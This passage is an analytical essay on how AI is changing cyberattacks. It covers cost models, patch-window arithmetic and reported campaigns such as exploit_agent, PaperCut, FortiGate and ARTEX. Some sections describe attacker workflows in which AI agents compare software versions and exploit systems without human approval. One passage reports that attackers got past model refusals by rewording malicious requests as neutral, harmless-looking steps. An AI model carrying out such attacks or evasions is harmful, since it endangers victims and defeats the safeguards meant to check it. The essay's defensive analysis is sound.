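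The records date from 2013 and earlier, and they don't identify the attackers. The pattern could also arise if only a handful of people could write exploits, which is closer to Murphy and Stone's view. Allodi and colleagues thought this less likely because several competing sellers offered different exploits on underground markets. AI that writes exploits would remove the obstacle under either explanation. But if attackers are avoiding unnecessary work, those whose old exploits still make good money have little reason to use it, unless it lets them attack machines they couldn't reach before.

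### Rarely used software and tailored extortion

Carlini and colleagues asked which of those unreached machines would become worth attacking. They used a simple formula for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Popular software attracts attackers because one exploit can be used against many users. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users. If AI makes finding flaws cheap enough, they become worth attacking too.

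To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked the reports and confirmed 19, 3 of them highly serious. Only one of the developers replied and fixed the flaw, which suggests much software of this kind stays vulnerable even after someone reports a problem.

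The whole search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The researchers judged this still too expensive for a criminal. They compared this cost with an average reward of $501 for reporting a similar flaw to companies with millions of users, which made popular targets much more attractive.

But the attack was probably close to breaking even. An attacker who spends $90 to find a flaw in software with 1,000 users has to earn only 9 cents per user to recover that money. That is just under the 10 to 18 cents criminals once charged for control of a home computer. A flaw in a browser extension usually gives less control than that, and the $90 excludes the human work of checking reports and writing exploits. But models have since become much better at that work, as the results in *ExploitGym* show. Prices for a given level of ability had also fallen quickly by 2025. GPT-4o mini, a small model,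 found passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, for less than a hundredth of the price.

Carlini and colleagues also studied what attackers do after they get in. Criminals had to choose between a crude attack on many people and a tailored attack on a few. Ransomware encrypts every victim's files because criminals don't have time to find out what each victim would pay most to protect. A language model could look through each victim's files and tailor the demand.

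In a test on half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company, a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. Language models found more than 600, and over 95% of their results were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so the extra passwords were worth finding only if each would bring in more than about 40 cents.

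A more capable model inferred from one employee's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model correctly altered the login code of five web applications to record users' passwords, although one application failed to restart afterwards.

These experiments bear on the main weakness in Murphy and Stone's argument because they suggest AI can reduce the cost of cash-out as well as of breaking in. In the break-even example, if AI cut cash-out work from $100 to $50 per break-in, an attempt would cost $15 and the attacks would be profitable again. A tailored demand might also persuade more victims to pay. If 4% paid instead of 2%, an attempt would be worth $40, and the attacks would be profitable even with $100 of cash-out work.

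Carlini and colleagues did not test whether real victims would pay, however, and an attacker who finds embarrassing information still has to launder any payment. Their evidence is strongest for reading files and writing code, and they provide little about the parts of cash-out that depend on banks, accomplices or avoiding the police.

### Expert estimates of the increase

None of this research measures how many more attacks AI will cause. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the increase with a four-factor model published in December 2025. They drew its baseline figures from threat reports, police and government data, and past cases, and assumed that attackers who used AI had unrestricted access to it.

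To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts considered a particular task, imagined a model that could solve that task and every easier one, and estimated the factor's value if attackers had that model. The small-business ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range.

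The nine human experts then discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. The researchers turned the answers into probability distributions, repeatedly drew values from one expert at a time, and multiplied the factors to get a range of yearly losses. The estimates of added risk therefore depend on the experts' judgement of what benchmark scores mean for real attacks.

Murray and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success in seven of the nine scenarios (an efficacy uplift above 1). AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The total number of attacks rose most in phishing by amateurs and in data theft with purchased passwords.

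The finding that attempts per attacker were never the largest factor is only weak evidence against the argument from scale, because a language model supplied most of the estimates. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, including the number of attackers and attempts, were up to 70% lower. The method may therefore understate the factors through which cheaper attacks would add risk.

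In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, the estimated risk fell when attackers had the AI available in October 2025. The explanation in the language model's output was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how its estimates expressed uncertainty. For example, a baseline with a 90% chance of $10 million in losses and a 10% chance of $1 billion would average $109 million. If the estimate with AI were a narrow range around $12 million, the average would fall by almost 90% even though the most likely loss had risen.

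Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which was significantly higher than the risk from the 2025 models. That estimate is probably the better guide to the strongest models of late 2026, but it leaves out improvements in defence because they assumed that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders.

Ratios of this kind also work badly for targets that attackers have so far ignored. In the break-even example, efficacy uplift is 1 because the success rate stays at 20%. Volume uplift is undefined because the number of attempts without AI, by which it is divided, is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledged the problem for new types of attack, giving the example of script kiddies who target a uranium processing plant. Estimating such a risk requires an absolute forecast of how many people would start attacking, and past attack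 records can't provide one.

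## Speed: the time between a fix and an attack

The break-even example treated soft targets as a fixed population of 100,000 firms with neglected servers, but the population changes whenever a software maker releases a fix. On that day, every system running the software has a publicly known flaw, including systems whose owners will install the fix a week later. Those better-run systems are in danger only if attackers can act before the fix is installed.

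Every fix opens a patch window on each system, lasting W days from release to installation. The preparation time, A, runs from the release of the fix until an attacker has a working exploit and starts using it. An attacker can use the flaw against a system for:

exposed time = W − A, or zero if W is smaller than A

A system with a 10-day patch window is safe from an attacker who needs 30 days, but is exposed for 9 days to one who needs a single day. (Some coverage uses "patch window" for the time owners have before attackers strike, which is A.)

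A well-run organisation that is a few days late installing fixes still has active defence if its staff watch for intruders, so the delay alone doesn't make it a fully soft target. But many organisations install fixes fairly promptly and have nobody watching, and installing fixes quickly may be their main protection.

### What a fix reveals about the flaw

Anyone can obtain the old and new versions of a program and compare them. The changed parts tend to be the ones that contained the flaw, so attackers can use the fix to work out how to attack any system that lacks it. A vague announcement from the maker protects those systems only a little, because attackers can still examine the changed code.

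An n-day is a software flaw with an available fix, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers think attackers find AI more useful for n-days because there is much less to read. A search for a zero-day may cover a whole program, whereas an n-day search mainly covers the versions before and after the fix and the maker's notes.

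Published information about a flaw can help an attacker a great deal. When Fang and colleagues withheld the official description of each flaw, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, though the descriptions may have helped partly by telling GPT-4 which public exploits to search for.

Details of a security flaw sometimes become public before the fix is released. In October 2026, this happened with PHP, a language used to build many websites. A video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code were both public before the official release, so attackers could start comparing the old and corrected code before website owners had a fix to install.

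### How preparation time changes the number of exposed systems

Suppose that the owners of 100,000 systems install a fix on this schedule:

| When the owner installs the fix | Share of systems | Open to an attack that starts on day 30 | Open to an attack that starts on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 20% | No | No |
| After 1 to 7 days | 25% | No | Yes |
| After 7 to 30 days | 30% | No | Yes |
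| After more than 30 days | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Never | 10% | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who needs one day after a fix is released finds 80,000 systems open, compared with 25,000 for an attacker who needs 30 days. The extra 55,000 all belong to owners who install fixes within a month. Systems that never get the fix are open to both attackers.

The comparison with 30 days overstates AI's advantage, however, because attackers without AI can often start sooner. For half of the flaws in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, public exploit code appeared within 12 days. If patches are installed at a steady rate between day 7 and day 30, about 48% of systems are still vulnerable on day 12. For an unskilled attacker who would otherwise wait for that code, AI therefore raises the share of vulnerable systems from 48% to 80%, assuming the public code works.

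Short exposures also add up. Suppose a firm installs 20 important fixes a year, each 10 days after release. It is never exposed to an attacker who needs 30 days to develop an exploit, but one who needs a day has 9 days to attack before each fix is installed, or up to 180 days a year if the periods don't overlap. Attackers ignore most flaws today, partly because exploits take work to develop, so real exposure would be much lower.

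An exposed system is not yet a victim, since an attacker still has to reach it in time. If attackers reach a given exposed system at an average rate of h times a day, the chance that at least one does so during E exposed days is:

1 − e^(−hE)

A system exposed for 9 days has about a 9% chance of being attacked if h is 0.01, and is almost certain to be attacked if h is 1. Fast preparation is therefore most dangerous when the attack also reaches many systems quickly.

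### An automated system that attacked from fixes

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous attack systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google's next quarterly report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, described something close to this in November, with attackers using language models to scan software updates continuously, work out which flaw each update fixed and build an attack, all without human involvement.

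Google's researchers found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. It compared popular web applications before and after each fix, wrote an exploit and, without needing anyone's approval, used it to attack sites still running the old version.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, such as exploring a network and guessing passwords. One script removed back doors that rival hackers had left on a site. The operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Information Age reported that the code contained comments in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking developer or operator but doesn't identify one.

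The finding is strong evidence that someone has automated every step from a published fix to an attempted break-in, but it is weaker evidence of harm. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* pointed out that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that an exploit written by the system had led to the data theft. Someone could have taken the data by guessing passwords, for example. Google's announcement also advertises its AI security products, which is a reason to be cautious about its language but not to doubt that the server exists.

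Google expected AI attacks to advance beyond exploit_agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported that the company expected sophisticated attacks with every stage automated to appear within three to six months.

AI-written exploits often fail. In the days after the PHP fix, people posted hundreds that did not work, and defenders had to test them to find the ones that did. Google also found that language models gave attackers invented details and nonexistent targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that wider reach would probably make up for lower success rates. That is plausible for an attacker who would accept any victim, but less so for one who needs to break into a particular company.

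### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case of fast preparation involves PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker warned that attackers were already exploiting the software. The company released fixes the next day, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026). The first attacks were therefore zero-day attacks, which no owner could have prevented by patching quickly.

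A different attack began on 31 August. GreyNoise (2026), which observes attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used OpenAI's Codex software to direct hundreds of agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents downloaded the warning and both versions of PaperCut, compared the versions, and tested exploits on a practice network.

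| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare the versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full administrative control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign starts, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds |
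| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers in 48 countries, 204 of them in education. GreyNoise thinks the number of schools and universities reflects PaperCut's customers rather than the attacker's preferences.

Preparation took just under four hours of work, but the first break-in came three days after the fix. Most of that delay passed before the attacker started. A system like exploit_agent, which watches for new fixes around the clock, would remove that wait.

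The four-hour figure may overstate how much the AI did alone. The agents began by searching for public exploits, and Rapid7 had published a technical overview of the flaws by 31 August. Security researchers had also used AI to build working attacks within a day of the disclosure. But the practice network and the comparison of versions show that the agents did much more than download someone else's tool.

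People were still involved. At one point the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber, a security company, traced the same campaign from a customer's server, and its report *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes showing that the user had interrupted a long scan. The company concluded that AI's strongest effect was to reduce human effort, since the techniques were familiar. One file sorted 291 failed targets by cause so that the next attempt could deal with each problem separately. Nobody was there to adjust Holm and Sommestad's fixed scripts in this way.

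The attacker gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks. In other networks it often gained a foothold but did not follow it up, so the campaign's final harm is unknown. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to others.

### Measured times from disclosure to attack

Published figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to conflict, largely because analysts measure from different starting points. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts from the release of the fix. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated that exploitation in 2025 began an average of seven days before the fix. The average was 63 days after the fix in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

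A negative average is weak evidence of how quickly attackers learn from fixes, because someone who attacks before a fix exists cannot have learned from it. A few early attacks can also make the average negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the fix and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7 days.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) measures the time from the publication of a CVE entry to the earliest evidence of exploitation, using the publication date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of the flaw. This measure is also imperfect, since the fix may come out on a different day and attacks may begin before anyone notices them.

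Using this method, Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months. The share exploited on or before publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. About 200 newly published flaws were attacked within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws rose sharply. Garrity concluded that early exploitation was holding steady and that people had overhyped AI's effect.

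The total of 200 includes attacks that came before publication and attacks that came soon after it, and only the later ones can depend on what publication revealed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts the two separately. Of the 884 flaws recorded for 2025, attackers first exploited 80 (9%) between 1 and 31 days after publication. In the first half of 2026, they first exploited 75 of 495 (15%) in that window. That is nearly as many in six months as in all of 2025, as one would expect if attackers were learning from disclosures faster.

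AI may not have caused the increase. Better detection could also make attacks appear sooner in the records, and six months is a short period. The data end before the PaperCut campaign, so they can't show whether attacks like it have become common.

### Machine speed before AI

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argued in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026) that automated attacks had been normal for decades and that AI had not brought attacks up to machine speed. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. SQL Slammer reached almost every vulnerable system in under 10 minutes in 2003. WannaCry spread to between 3 million and 16 million computers.

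These examples show that attackers could automate spreading long before language models, but not that they could automate preparing the exploit. People wrote the code that WannaCry and Slammer used, and they had plenty of time. Microsoft released a fix about two months before WannaCry appeared, and the exploit, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, leaked a month before the worm. Microsoft fixed Slammer's flaw six months before that worm appeared. On the invented schedule above, everyone who installed fixes within 30 days would have been safe from both.

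Emotet, another of Hutchins's examples, had infected 1.6 million systems by the time police took it down in January 2021. It spread by email rather than through software flaws. It stole victims' messages and contacts, then sent malicious replies in existing conversations, where recipients were more likely to trust them. Emotet is good evidence that criminals could automate deception without modern AI, but installing every fix on the day it was released would not have made anyone safer from it.

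Hutchins also observed that language models are much slower than ordinary code. This matters little if the model writes the exploit once and ordinary code delivers it. In the PaperCut campaign, the agents built a conventional program that could process up to 200 targets at a time. A worm that spread like WannaCry but appeared a day after the fix would find far more vulnerable machines than WannaCry did, and the model would be needed only for the first day's work.

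Some of Hutchins's evidence quickly became outdated. He estimated from AISI's April test that Mythos Preview would cost $8,000 to $42,000 per successful network takeover, enough to hire several human hackers. By December, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on a harder network cost $168. His claim that attackers were not adopting AI at scale also looks weaker after the November reports on exploit_agent and on ARTEX, a free AI attack kit.

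### When faster attacks do more harm

Hutchins's argument is stronger on what happens after a break-in. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another or to gain greater privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. But the average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

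Mandiant's data show a similar acceleration, but AI was not the main cause. The median time for one criminal group to hand a compromised system to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to the first group installing the second group's software during the initial break-in.

Speed after entry matters only if it gets the attacker ahead of the defenders. In the PaperCut campaign, where the attacker took full control of a network, it needed between 5 and 144 minutes. The result for a victim depends on how long it takes to detect the intruder, decide what to do and cut off access:

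| Time the defenders need | Attacker needs 144 minutes | Attacker needs 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Attacker succeeds | Attacker succeeds |
| 1 hour | Defenders stop the attack | Attacker succeeds |
| 1 minute | Defenders stop the attack | Defenders stop the attack |

The faster attack changes the outcome only in the middle row. Soft targets mostly fall in the top row because they have little active defence. Even among the organisations Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. For such victims, an attack that takes minutes instead of hours does little extra damage, although it frees the attacker to move on to other targets.

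The bottom row is close to what Hutchins recommends. Without AI, security software can automatically isolate a machine and lock its accounts when it detects the theft of login details. A 30-minute human review would be too slow against the average intruder of 2025, even if an AI system raised the alarm instantly.

Speed before entry changes which systems an attacker can get into at all. Faster attacks put owners who take days or longer to install fixes at risk, but make no difference to those who install them within hours or never do. Official advice has begun to reflect this. India's cybersecurity agency asks organisations to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". A directive from CISA, the American agency, sets deadlines as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws. Only about a third of British businesses have a policy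 of installing updates within 14 days.

A three-day deadline would have given PaperCut's customers a fix before the mass campaign began on 1 September, while a 14-day deadline would have left them exposed throughout it. But researchers soon found ways around the early fixes. At the end of August, 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations tracked by the security company Huntress ran versions too old to have any fix. Their owners had to upgrade or block web access from untrusted addresses, as PaperCut had advised on 27 August, a day before the first fix.

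## What recorded AI-assisted attacks on weak systems show

The PaperCut campaign is one of several recorded attacks in which someone used AI against poorly defended systems. These records are the most direct evidence of how criminals use models outside tests. Assessing the objection that existing tools already make such attacks possible requires knowing, for each case, what weakness let the attacker in, what the attacker could have done without AI, and whether AI changed the attack's scale, speed or cost. Investigators can usually identify the weakness, but the rest is harder to establish because nobody sees the same attacker work without AI.

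### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. FortiGates are Fortinet firewalls that control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network, and many also let staff connect from home. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon's investigators thought the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably after money.

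The attacker got in through firewall management pages that owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second authentication factor, rather than by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker scanned for these pages, tried commonly reused passwords, and copied the configuration file from each firewall that accepted one. These files describe the network's layout and contain recoverable passwords, including those staff use to connect remotely.

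With these passwords, the attacker logged in to internal networks and used free, well-known tools, including the scanner Nuclei. At several organisations, the attacker took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a network's user accounts, and copied all the login details it held. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting files, but Amazon did not report any ransomware.

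The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for extra advice when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The models also wrote scripts to sort the stolen configuration files, automate connections and scan for new targets.

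All but the simplest attacks mostly failed. The attacker's notes describe attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities on systems whose owners had already installed the fix, or that ran a version without the flaw. The attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or improvise when a plan didn't work, and moved on when a network was difficult. In the notes on one confirmed victim, the attacker admitted that the most important systems were "well-protected".

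An unskilled attacker could have done the first part of this, guessing passwords, without AI. Mirai also spread this way. It compromised devices much faster than the FortiGate attacker, who averaged about 15 a day, but it had far more potential targets.

AI probably mattered more once the attacker was inside a network, where free tools help beginners least. Sorting hundreds of configuration files and exploring each network by hand would have taken one person a long time. Amazon judged that the attacker reached a scale that would once have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". This is the opinion of experienced investigators, but Amazon offered no comparison case, such as a similar group that attempted the same campaign without AI, and did not estimate how large the team would have been.

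Attackers could also automate attacks on these firewalls without AI. Ankura (2026) described another sustained and probably automated campaign against FortiGates that began in mid-January and exploited a flaw in their login service.

The figure of 600 devices is also an imperfect measure of harm. Some organisations owned several of the devices, and other devices seem to have belonged to service providers, whose firewalls may protect many customers. Amazon said only that the attacker had taken over Active Directory at "multiple" organisations.

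The campaign is reasonable evidence that AI helped someone with modest skills attack more weakly defended targets, but poor evidence that it helped with any given target, since the attacker kept giving up on the harder ones. That failure on harder targets may already be out of date as a guide to what AI makes possible, because this attacker had to carry out much of the models' advice. In RAND's retest a few months later, an agent carried out the steps itself and solved every challenge.

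Amazon has a commercial interest, and its post recommends several of its own security products. But its main advice, to use strong passwords and a second login check, doesn't require buying them. Press reports add little independent confirmation; Cybersecurity Dive, for example, based its article on Amazon's findings.

### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

By the autumn, attackers could automate more of an attack with ARTEX, a free tool for authorised security tests that appeared on GitHub in July 2026. It connects to a language model that the user chooses and directs several AI agents through the stages of an attack. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

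The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using the ARTEX kit since at least August, and that it let people with little technical knowledge attack several targets at once (Phillips, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*, 2026). By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (International Business Times, 2026) cautions that this figure doesn't show how many were in criminal use.

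The alert's clearest example of an attack on weak systems is from South Korea, where an attacker stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The institutions lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, according to International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026).

At one bank, the attacker reportedly got in through a service that lets brokers check the progress of loans, and at another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) dates the campaign to late September and early October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI thinks ARTEX is particularly effective against systems like these, which get less attention than an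 organisation's main applications.

An attacker without AI could have stolen as much data. The TalkTalk intruders accessed the details of more than twice as many people, after a teenager had found the vulnerability with a free tool. But that tool looked for one common type of mistake, whereas ARTEX can try many approaches and choose its next step based on the results, which should help most with custom software. AI also seems to have let one person handle more targets, since researchers think a single attacker broke into several institutions within a short time.

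CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old based in China. The attacker's records show that they asked an AI system where criminals sell stolen Korean data and requested a résumé presenting the campaign's results. Someone experienced in selling data would probably have known where to go, so AI may have helped a newcomer break in. The questions also suggest that the attacker still had to work out how to make money from the data.

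Investigators learned so much about this attacker because he or she left the files on servers anyone could open. The FortiGate attacker and the operator of exploit_agent made the same mistake. Some of the best-documented cases therefore involve careless people, and more careful attackers may be getting better results from the same tools.

The FBI also said that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access, such as administrator rights, often comes before the theft or damage, so whole attacks may take longer than some people have inferred from this figure. The FBI gave three hours as an example of the fastest cases, not as an average. Without a matching figure for similar intrusions using ordinary tools, we can't tell how much time AI saved.

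### High-speed password guessing

In a very fast ARTEX attack between 10 and 14 October, someone tried to guess the passwords of 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Account locks stopped almost 98% of the attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

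A few months earlier, an apparently conventional campaign had guessed passwords faster. Huntress recorded more than 81 million login attempts against its customers' Microsoft accounts in two weeks of June. The attackers got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations, according to Cyber Security News' *Massive Password Stealing Attack Targeting Microsoft 365 Users* (2026). TechRadar's *81 million login attempts hit Microsoft 365 accounts* attributed the campaign's success to leaked passwords and badly configured access rules.

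| | June campaign | ARTEX campaign in October |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 5 days |
| Login attempts | Over 81 million | Over 151,000 |
| Attempts per minute | About 4,000 on average | 2,900 at the peak |
| Accounts entered | At least 78 | 0 |

The June attackers got into about one account per million attempts. At that rate, 151,000 attempts would open 0.15 accounts on average, so ARTEX's failure to open any is unsurprising and doesn't show that the kit is useless. The speed of the guessing doesn't show that AI made the kit more dangerous. Criminals have had the means for this kind of attack for some time. Help Net Security's *Massive botnet hits Microsoft 365 accounts* (2025) describes an earlier network of more than 130,000 hijacked devices that guessed passwords in a way that often avoided security alerts.

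Microsoft blamed the October attack on Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group did much better with login details stolen from applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. With those details, the group tried to sign in to the Microsoft cloud environments of more than 2,250 customers, and Huntress found successful sign-ins at more than 300.

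The attackers came in through a supplier whose applications already had access, so the customers were not necessarily weakly defended. AI may also have contributed little to the final sweep, because the sign-ins followed a sorted list and came a few seconds apart, which Huntress read as "a script working from a target list". Microsoft, however, thought ARTEX had sped up the scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of the stolen application logins.

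Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and its usual methods include password guessing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The case is therefore evidence that an established group found ARTEX worth using, but not that the kit gave unskilled people the same abilities.

### Old methods and higher volume

CrowdStrike studied another established group, Vapor Panda, which used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations between 17 and 29 October. Some of the attacks succeeded. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said AI had let an already sophisticated group target hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

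In an ABC News report carried by WOKV, Meyers said of the vulnerabilities and exploits that "there's nothing new under the sun here", but that the tools allowed "more volume than a human could possibly do". This supports the objection's exception for scale, though comparing the tools with a human is fair only for some tasks. Ordinary software already guesses passwords faster than any person, but it usually can't examine 200 unfamiliar networks and decide what to try on each, so AI's advantage in that task is probably much larger.

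There is less evidence on cost. Researchers estimated that each Vapor Panda intrusion attempt used about 1.4 billion input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. If a million tokens cost 10 cents, an attempt would cost $140, almost as much as the $150 that made human attacks unprofitable in the break-even example. A government that wants secrets may be willing to pay this, but someone trying to extort small firms may not. Vapor Panda may have paid much less by running models on its own machines.

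Attackers can also make other people pay for the AI they use. Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents searching for stolen keys to commercial AI models and using them to fund further searches. Amazon was moderately confident that ARTEX was involved, but couldn't verify what the agents reported about systems outside its decoys. The FBI found that the attack kit's users mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and had no visible safeguards when the user described the work as a security test.

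### Anthropic's banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how attackers typically use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample from Anthropic, 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods.

Most people in the sample used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, while only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (moving between machines inside a network). Active Directory attacks were also relatively uncommon. If AI helps unskilled attackers most with the steps after entry, most of these people were not yet using it for those steps.

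Between the two halves of the year, the use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this shift as one of the study's main conclusions. Guru and colleagues are more cautious in their longer account, where they call the shift "subtle" and note that the most common techniques changed little.

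The study also found that the number of techniques people used differed only slightly by skill. The least skilled used about 16 on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concluded that the number of techniques is no longer a good sign of an attacker's skill, since AI can perform technical tasks for people who lack the skill.

That is plausible, but the small gap doesn't mean that beginners now do almost as much damage as experts, because someone who asks a model for help with 16 techniques may fail at all of them. Anthropic's highest-risk case, the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues thought the campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude Code carry out a chain of steps with little human help.

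Anthropic also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score ranks cases for attention, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise doesn't mean that harm increased by 70%.

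Some of the rise may not be real, because the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Suppose that in each half of the year, 800 attackers use Claude only for preparation and 200 use it inside networks, and that Anthropic rates only the second group as medium risk or higher. If it becomes better at detecting that group, the results might look like this:

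| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Caught using Claude for preparation | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Caught using Claude inside networks | 40 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of caught accounts at medium risk or higher | 33% | 56% |

In this invented example, attackers behave the same way all year, yet the shares match Anthropic's. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also saw more requests for help inside networks, but detection also affects how many of those requests they see.

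The sample could equally understate the problem. It excludes people who use other companies' models, as most ARTEX users apparently do, and people who hide their purpose well. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes attackers who avoided refusals by replacing openly malicious instructions with neutral verbs. The agents completed a series of harmless-looking tasks that together formed an attack. People who work this way are less likely to appear among banned accounts, and may well be more capable than the people who were banned.

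### What the totals of exploited flaws show

Counts of software flaws avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on catching an attacker using a particular model. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 recorded flaws for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's slightly higher count had passed 100,000 the day before.

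Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck describes this share as stable, which can sound reassuring. But a stable share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws:

1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670

1.4% × 97,664 ≈ 1,370

The second result is very close to the real figure. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). But the first result is too low, because VulnCheck added 884 in 2025, or about 1.8% of the flaws recorded that year. The number of exploited flaws has therefore risen by 54%, while their share of all recorded flaws has fallen somewhat. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also shows the share falling, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

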